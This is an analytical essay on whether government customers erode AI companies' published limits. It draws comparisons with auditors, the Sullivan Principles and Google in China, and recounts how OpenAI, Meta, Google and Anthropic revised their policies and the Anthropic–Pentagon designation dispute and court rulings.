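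But liability can't be the whole explanation. American auditors still faced lawsuits in the period Lim studied, yet they seem to have given higher-paying clients more room on accruals. Across these studies, favours tend to turn up where outsiders would have trouble spotting them: in accruals, unpublished audit adjustments and securities with many tranches. None of the studies compared auditors with rating agencies directly, so this is only an inference, though Efing and Hau's finding on complexity is a fairly direct test of it among rating agencies.

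Later rules seem to have protected the independence of auditors more than that of rating agencies. After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says the effort to keep auditors independent seems to be working so far. Rating agencies kept selling other services, and in 2015 Moody's took in $1.2 billion from analytics and $2.3 billion from ratings.

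### The Sullivan Principles in South Africa

American companies in South Africa under apartheid, the system of laws that segregated the country by race, claimed to be helping to reform it. Auditors don't usually make that claim about their clients. The companies' code of conduct came from Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia who sat on the board of General Motors. At first he wanted General Motors to leave South Africa, and at its annual meeting in May 1971 he spoke for a shareholder resolution to withdraw, which won 1.29 percent of the votes. Over the next few years he came to think that the companies could do some good by staying.

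Sullivan launched his principles on 1 March 1977. The twelve original signatories included General Motors, Ford, IBM and Mobil, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Sullivan Principles*. As Webb (2023), in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, sets out, they promised to:

- end segregation in workplaces, canteens and washrooms
- treat all employees fairly
- give equal pay for equal or comparable work
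- train black and other non-white staff for skilled and supervisory jobs
- promote more of them into management
- improve employees' housing, schooling, transport and health outside work.

*Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003) points out that the original code stayed within South African law. It did not ask companies to recognise black trade unions or defy the rules reserving skilled jobs for white people. The oil company Caltex wrote that it would follow the principles as far as the country's laws allowed. An all-lawful-uses clause has the same weakness, because the government whose conduct is in question can decide how much the promise covers.

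The code also dealt mainly with how companies treated their workers, not with what the state did with their products. Sullivan had toughened it by 1985 to require signatories to oppose apartheid publicly, but they could still sell strategic goods to the South African military. The state's use of a company's products had become an issue at Polaroid in 1970, when two black employees discovered that the government was using the company's film for the passes that controlled black people's movements. Their campaign led Polaroid to stop its sales in the country.

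Companies had strong reasons to sign. Under pressure from students, Harvard and other universities began using the code to decide which shares to keep. Signings more than doubled in 1984–85, and the man in charge of scoring the companies told the Los Angeles Times (*More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid*) that many were responding to bills in Congress.

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little scored the companies, and the signatories paid it about $18,000 a month. Companies filled in questionnaires about themselves. The firm asked them to confirm some figures, such as payroll, with their local auditors, but it did no independent research and never consulted workers or unions. Only the figures for spending on community projects were fully verified. Managers, some of whom had bonuses tied to their companies' grades, realized that donations were the surest way to get a good grade. By June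 1985 the signatories had spent more than $15 million on projects such as schools and clinics, but nobody had measured what the money achieved.

In 1983 the scheme dropped 30 of its 146 signatories after some had failed to report and others had refused to pay, according to the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*. But a company could refuse to deal with a black union and keep its grade. Far more American companies had top ratings than had signed agreements to recognise such a union. Webb writes that only nine had signed by 1982, three years after a government commission recommended legal rights for black unions.

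*The Sullivan Principles* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986) reported that in May 1985 Sullivan said he would call on all American companies to leave South Africa if apartheid was still in place two years later. Apartheid was still in place in 1987, and he made the call. He argued that by then anyone would take the companies' presence as support for the government. His test was hard to manipulate because it depended on what happened in South Africa rather than on the companies' grades. But it bound only him, and some signatories stayed and continued to cite his principles without his involvement.

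Defenders claimed that a lot had changed. In 1985 an Exxon spokesperson told the Multinational Monitor that the achievements included the organisation of black unions and the repeal of the ban on mixed marriages. It's hard to credit the code with the unions, because so few signatories recognised one. Better evidence for the code is that the share of supervisory jobs held by black, Coloured and Asian staff at signatory companies rose from 3 to 16 percent between 1977 and 1993. But there is no comparison with companies that never signed, and Seidman found no evidence that the gap between black and white wages narrowed.

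Webb makes a more persuasive case for the code's value. She interviewed former workers and trade unionists and found that they had used it as leverage against employers such as Ford and Colgate-Palmolive. They had their own reasons to enforce the companies' public promises and could quote them back. Reid Weedon, who ran the scoring, described a local manager who had raised his subsidiary from the bottom grade to the top one. A day later, the American parent announced that it was selling the subsidiary to a South African group, and the new owners told him to stop the work he had begun under the principles. Weedon had an interest in defending the scheme, but his story supports the idea that a careful company's exit can make room for a careless one.

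Seidman concludes that the companies accepted the code, and then its tougher versions, because outside activists kept demanding that they leave. If so, people who rejected the strategy of staying and using influence from inside supplied much of the pressure it needed to work.

### Google in China and the Global Network Initiative

Google's Chinese search service is a closer parallel to AI, because the government wanted to change what the product itself did. Google's main site was slow in China, and the authorities sometimes blocked it. In January 2006 the company opened a local version, Google.cn, and agreed to leave out results that the authorities prohibited. It argued that people in China would still get more information than they would without Google.cn.

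Google kept some limits. It told users when it had removed results, and it did not host email or blogs in China, where the police could have demanded users' data. Yahoo had already given the authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, Shi Tao. Google also said at the start that it would reconsider if it could not achieve its aims.

In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had attacked its systems, partly to get into the email accounts of human rights activists. It said it would no longer censor its search results and complained that the authorities had been tightening limits on online speech. In March it began sending mainland users to its uncensored Hong Kong site, though the Chinese government's filters could still block what they found. Baidu, a Chinese rival that already had more users, was ready to take the rest of the market.

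Google accommodated the Chinese government for four years and was still able to leave. But there is little sign that its presence made censorship there milder, and the government could manage without it. Google's decision to leave also wasn't final, because it later worked on a new censored search app for China, which The Intercept revealed in 2018. Google told the US Senate in July 2019 that it had ended the project.

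Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008, together with human rights groups, academics and investors. Its member companies promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments ask them to censor material or hand over data. Independent assessors periodically review each company's policies and a selection of real cases. The initiative's board, which includes people from outside the industry, then decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to keep its promises.

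These assessors can check more than Arthur D. Little did. They can examine how a company handled a particular demand, including who approved the response and whether the company tried to narrow the demand. But they mainly judge a company's procedures rather than find out what happened to the people affected. A company can also withhold legally privileged information and anything the law forbids it to disclose.

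That last exception matters most for national security. In October 2013, after Edward Snowden exposed secret American surveillance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from the initiative. It said it could no longer stand behind the assessments when the law stopped companies from speaking openly about what the government required of them. The board reported in January 2014 that all three founders were compliant, although the assessors could not examine secret national security demands. An assessor with the same powers would have similar trouble examining an AI model on a classified network.

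### Carrying the evidence over to AI companies

When suppliers stood up to a client or a host government, there was usually someone else who could punish them for giving in. Auditors had to worry about investors and regulators, and American companies in South Africa had to worry about universities and Congress. An AI company has employees and commercial customers who may object if it drops a red line. Lawsuits will probably restrain AI companies less than they restrain auditors, because people whom an agency secretly monitors seldom find out which software it used, and American law protects military contractors from some claims when the government approved the design.

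Outsiders also need to be able to see the decision. A defence ministry can classify almost everything about how it uses a model, a power that an ordinary audit client doesn't have over its auditor's report.

How a company is organised may also matter. Losing one client could badly hurt a local office of a Big Five accounting firm, even though it would barely affect the firm as a whole. Likewise, the Pentagon may provide a tiny part of an AI company's revenue but nearly all of its defence team's work. According to Reynolds and Francis, accounting firms dealt with this by setting firm-wide rules on which clients to accept, and by sharing profits across offices so that a partner gained less from keeping a risky client. An AI company could similarly give the final say on safety limits to people whose pay doesn't depend on the government account.

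Other differences make an AI company's position harder than an auditor's. Investors value an audit because it is independent, so an auditor that gives in to a client makes its own audits less valuable. A military customer is buying a capable model and may see the supplier's independent judgement as a defect. An auditor that refuses a client mostly risks losing the fees, so its penalty for refusal in the bargaining model is close to zero, but the Pentagon can bar a supplier from other work.

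The older studies can suggest where to look for leniency, but the size of any effect won't carry over either. Those studies compared thousands of audits and more than a thousand pairings of deals and rating agencies, while only a handful of companies sell frontier AI to the Pentagon, and most of the relevant decisions are secret.

An American AI company also cannot leave the way Google left China. Google had its headquarters, most of its income and a sympathetic government elsewhere, and the companies in South Africa answered to shareholders and lawmakers in the United States. If an American AI company refuses the Pentagon, the same government still regulates it and controls its export licences.

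## How AI companies revised their public commitments

A customer's influence may appear in a company's published rules before it appears in a contract, because the company can change those rules on its own. Between January 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened at least one published limit, usually while doing or seeking government work. This timing is weak evidence that government customers caused the changes, because the companies were also competing with one another and almost any revision in that period would have fallen close to some government deal.

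The possible causes should leave different traces, though:

- A company under pressure from a customer should loosen the rule that stands in the customer's way and leave the rest alone.
- A company worried about competitors should loosen rules that cost it speed or sales, whoever the customer is.
- A company responding to a new administration should make its change after the election.
- A company that has found a rule badly drawn should be able to name a good use that the rule blocked, and its repair should be about as narrow as the fault.

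More than one of these can be true of the same revision.

### OpenAI drops "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had replaced this with a rule not to "harm yourself or others", which kept "develop or use weapons" as an example but dropped "military and warfare".

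OpenAI did not announce the change. When The Intercept asked about it, a spokesperson first described a general rewrite to make the policy clearer. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that these tools would help secure open source software that industry and critical infrastructure rely on, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses covered them.

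That is a fair complaint about the old rule, because a ban shouldn't stop a company from fixing holes in widely used software. But OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity instead of deleting the whole category. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording allowed support for military operations as long as the work didn't involve developing weapons in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought that OpenAI had shifted its emphasis from safety to legality, and pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful. Two years later, the Pentagon made legality its general standard.

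The prospect of military sales played a part in this change, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon asked for it or threatened anything, and the Pentagon did not give OpenAI its prototype award until mid-2025. Palazzolo suggested in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open up the lucrative defence market. That explanation fits the breadth of the deletion better than OpenAI's cybersecurity example does.

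OpenAI may also have given up less than the wording suggests. The Intercept reported in 2023 that the company would not say whether it would enforce the ban. Some military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork, and Microsoft, a large defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in the company, was reselling OpenAI's software.

### Exceptions for chosen governments

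Anthropic changed its policy more narrowly. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that it would write into its contracts with selected government agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to spot covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. That November it announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company, and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

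This change looks much more like the repair of a badly written rule, because Anthropic named the uses it wanted to allow and left its other limits in place. It also plainly accommodated customers Anthropic hoped to win. The drawback is that Anthropic could widen an agency's exception without changing its published general policy, and outsiders can't read the contracts.

Meta also kept its rule but exempted the American government. The terms for its Llama models, which are free to download, prohibited their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024 Meta said that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that this would help the United States stay ahead of China in AI.

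Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older version of Llama. Meta called this use unauthorised, but it can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded. The ban was flawed because it held back the American military, which had lawyers to read the terms, but did little to stop China's. Only the timing suggests that the Reuters story prompted the change, and Meta had probably begun making arrangements with its contractors well before the story appeared. Sales can't explain much either, since Meta was giving the models away, although it may have wanted goodwill in Washington.

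All these changes came while Joe Biden was president, and Meta made its change the day before the election that Donald Trump won. Biden's administration was urging national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Trump's return can't have started the companies' move towards military work, even if some were preparing for his return.

### Google removes its pledge

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would not pursue technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons or other technologies meant mainly to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," or anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

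The pledge allowed Google to keep selling to militaries. Pichai said at the time that the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and in December 2022 Google won a place on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) compared the old clause on human rights with its replacement. Google now promised due diligence to "align with user goals, social responsibility" and the same principles of international law and human rights. Those principles, once the basis of a prohibition, became one aim among several, alongside serving the user. If the user is an army, its goals may be what the old clause was meant to limit.

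Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new principles in a blog post, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that there was a global competition for leadership, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). This is a reason to work with democratic governments, which Google was already doing, but it doesn't identify a problem with the 2018 list. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the blog post, which didn't mention them.

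Many people connected the change with the new administration. Pichai had attended Trump's inauguration two weeks earlier, and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), a statement from an American privacy group, noted that Trump had just cancelled Biden's executive order on AI safety. But the cancellation only freed companies from duties the government had placed on them, such as sharing some test results, so Google could still have kept its own promises. Timing is the only public evidence linking Google's change to the new president or to the Pentagon award it received five months later.

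Competition partly explains why Google revised its pledge. By February 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all begun to allow defence work, and Google's pledge may have made it look like a reluctant supplier. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic still prohibited weapons work in their general usage policies, so Google could have matched them and kept much of its pledge. Of all the revisions aimed at government work, this one is the hardest to justify as a correction to a faulty rule.

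### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's biggest revision was to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework first published in September 2023 for preventing catastrophes such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

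Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risks acceptable. If a new model reached a set level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have matching protections ready or stop.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a new version (2026) that separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It moved many of the stronger measures for more dangerous models, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state stealing them, into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

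The change to the scaling policy was probably unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although the new version came out the same week the company refused to give up its two red lines. The policy governs which models Anthropic trains and releases, while the Pentagon was demanding freedom to use a model it already had. Loosening the policy therefore gave the department neither of the uses in dispute. To give the Pentagon what it wanted, Anthropic would have had to drop the red lines, and it could have done that without changing the scaling policy.

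Anthropic blamed competition, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared, having to choose between pausing and falling behind, had not yet arisen when it gave up the promise.

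The old rule was also, arguably, badly designed. Reaching a new threshold could have triggered very expensive measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason to decide that its models had not reached it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has also said that some very demanding security standards, such as Security Level 5 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, cannot currently be met. He thought strong enough regulation was unlikely. Politics may have contributed indirectly here, because a company can more easily promise to stop alone if it expects the law to stop its rivals soon afterwards.

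How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the promise was. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but conceded that people had easily got the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that impression.

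They disliked Anthropic's revision at first but changed their minds. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option to a promise that nobody would follow in practice. They also welcome the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. But they accept that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause.

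Their argument is a good one for honesty, but they underrate what even a doubtful promise can do. Breaking the old commitment would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of its staff, regulators and customers, so people inside the company who wanted to slow down could cite that risk. In the bargaining model, the revision lowers B for every later decision to press ahead.

The new arrangements are also likely to be weakest for government work. Anthropic can redact parts of a Risk Report because of national security restrictions or contracts with third parties. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can dramatically speed up research. The officer responsible for the policy checks that major contracts are consistent with it, but probably only staff and directors will learn the result.

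Anthropic had also loosened the policy earlier, for reasons that seem unrelated to governments. On 14 May 2025 it changed its security standard for models that might help novices build biological weapons, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that eight days later the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic argued that amateurs were far more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. That is plausible, but because the change came so soon before the launch, Anthropic will find it hard to persuade outsiders that the deadline played no part.

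Anthropic at least publishes each new version with a list of changes, and its board has to approve every change. Readers can compare the four further versions it issued between April and July 2026. OpenAI's deletion in 2024 might have gone unnoticed for much longer if a reporter had not spotted it.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Companies can also neglect a promise without changing its wording. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, beginning in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) used a rubric for the eight commitments to score each company on its public disclosures.

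The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. The average score on that promise was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero means that outsiders have nothing to check. It doesn't prove that a company's security is poor, because the study measured disclosure and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. The scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of government customers, because the study didn't track each company before and after it won a contract, and the eight commitments cover matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content, not military use. OpenAI, for example, scored highest after it had removed its ban on military use.

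A study of whether defence work causes companies to change their safety commitments would have to score the same companies every year and compare those that took defence work with those that didn't. Few companies build frontier models, and so many of them now sell to the Pentagon that almost none would be left for comparison.

### The steps of November 2026

Companies sometimes make their commitments stricter. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay asking Congress for laws to slow the development of frontier AI, and described what Anthropic was already doing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, listed the main steps:

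- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next generation, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at catching misuse.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

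Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. He noted that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A government can evidently push companies towards more caution as well as less, as resource dependence theory would predict.

The delay came only nine months after Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause. The company had kept a narrower promise to delay if it held a clear lead over its rivals and couldn't yet make a strong case that its model was safe. But Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it doubtful that this promise applied, so the delay seems to have been a new decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as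 saying the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it then had.

Anthropic may have had other motives for the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the announcement came soon after the company's shares began trading, and that they rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Safety researchers had been criticising the company for months, more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Rumours also circulated that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, though Amodei said no incident had prompted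 the delay.

The evidence for these motives is again mostly timing, and a reader who accepts it against Google should also accept it against Anthropic. Even so, the criticism matters whatever Amodei's private reasons were. If it did push Anthropic to slow down, staff, researchers and the public can pressure AI companies to be more careful, much as activists pressured the companies in South Africa.

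None of the four steps restricts what a government may do with Claude. They show that a company can tighten its commitments under commercial competition, which is some evidence against the idea that commitments only erode. They don't show that a company would do so if a powerful customer objected, because no customer is known to have objected.

The six-week delay may also do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI could speed up its own development, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does not stop.

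The same group expects waiting periods to be more effective. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The estimates assume that companies keep to the wait for as long as AI is accelerating its own progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

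*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Both sets of estimates come from one model of events that have not happened, and Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. Both sets also measure only time, while Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its next model from theft and improve its alignment. A delay of two or three days in dangerous capabilities would be a poor measure of whether it had succeeded. The outside evaluators will be better able to judge that in January, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

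## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Nine months before it delayed its next model, Anthropic refused to drop its two red lines, safety commitments that the Pentagon, a customer, objected to. The government responded by trying to cut it off from federal work and from every company that does business with the armed forces. The lawsuits that followed put emails, memoranda and sworn statements on the public record, so outsiders can follow this negotiation far more closely than other AI companies' talks with the Pentagon.

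### Two years of accommodation

Through its 2024 partnership with Palantir, Anthropic put Claude on a platform cleared for information up to "secret". Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* reports that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model on classified systems.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, described what happened next. National security users had their own models, called Claude Gov, from March 2025. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The Pentagon had not identified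 any supply chain risk in the company before March 2026.

Anthropic loosened its limits over the same period. Its 2024 exceptions for government agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis but still banned malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon users also allowed offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic kept its two red lines, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, throughout.

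In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an all-lawful-uses clause that would also cover its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those two. A sceptic could see the concessions it made before refusing as steady erosion that happened to stop at two limits. But these were the only limits Anthropic never gave up, which suggests that it was still judging for itself which ones mattered.

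### The emails

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails, which run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, became public in a court filing on 30 June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*).

Amodei's arguments were mostly about how the model behaves. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The objection to autonomous weapons could therefore lapse as models improve, but resolving the objection to surveillance depends as much on Congress as on engineers. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

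Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses. He later swore that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, Michael had identified a real difficulty, since a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to answer a request for an exception.

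On 3 January American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. An Anthropic executive asked Palantir about it, and Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might one day disable its software. Anthropic denied that it had meant to criticise the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude. The raid worsened the dispute but didn't start it, since the Pentagon had demanded an end to all restrictions months earlier.

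The private emails stayed courteous while the public argument grew harsher. In February a senior official told Axios that the government would make sure Anthropic's leaders "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

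The two threats contradict each other, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that the government can't do without it. They make more sense as two ways to pressure Anthropic, neither of which is available to an ordinary buyer.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, when Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help.

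Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, the order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the General Services Administration suspended it on its platform for other agencies. The Treasury removed it within a week. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

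The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

Lin saw this email as evidence that the Pentagon's fears were a pretext. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract allowed. If that were true, a new contract would not have removed the risk, so their argument doesn't fit the more innocent explanation of the email, that a negotiator may consider a supplier a risk on its current terms but acceptable on better ones.

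### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review designations under the newer law.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
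| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| **First order** | 26 March: blocks the government's measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| **Ruling** | 27 August: strikes down the designation | 25 September: upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| **Was it retaliation for speech?** | Yes | No |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin held that it had not proved this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which officials praised Claude and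 nobody called the company a threat.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no warning and no chance to correct a basic misunderstanding of how its technology works.

Finally, Lin held that the older law targets hidden sabotage, not a company that argues openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped several of the law's safeguards. It had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but its letters to Congress did not discuss any. Its own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

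Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order breached the separation of powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, because nobody disputed that it could choose its suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

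Katsas wrote September's majority opinion, and Rao joined him. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it at length. The majority held that the newer law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour with "noble intentions", but wrote that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

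The majority also thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They thought any failure to warn Anthropic had done no harm, because the company answered the Pentagon's evidence later and Hegseth still turned it down in June. They also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

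Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", and argued that it should likewise cover only deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that otherwise, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are compatible on what counts as a supply chain risk, because the laws define it differently, and the majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. But the rulings conflict on why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the social media orders better, since a ban on all business with military contractors goes far beyond protecting the Pentagon's systems. The majority were reviewing a narrower exclusion, which a refused contract term could plausibly explain. Their explanation is more worrying for other suppliers, because it means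 that refusing a term can be enough on its own to justify exclusion, whereas Lin's gives a company that refuses quietly some protection.

The D.C. ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors run for it. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude and lets military contractors buy it for unrelated work. WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases, according to Bot Mutiny.

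On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that had shown no hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 21 October 2026).

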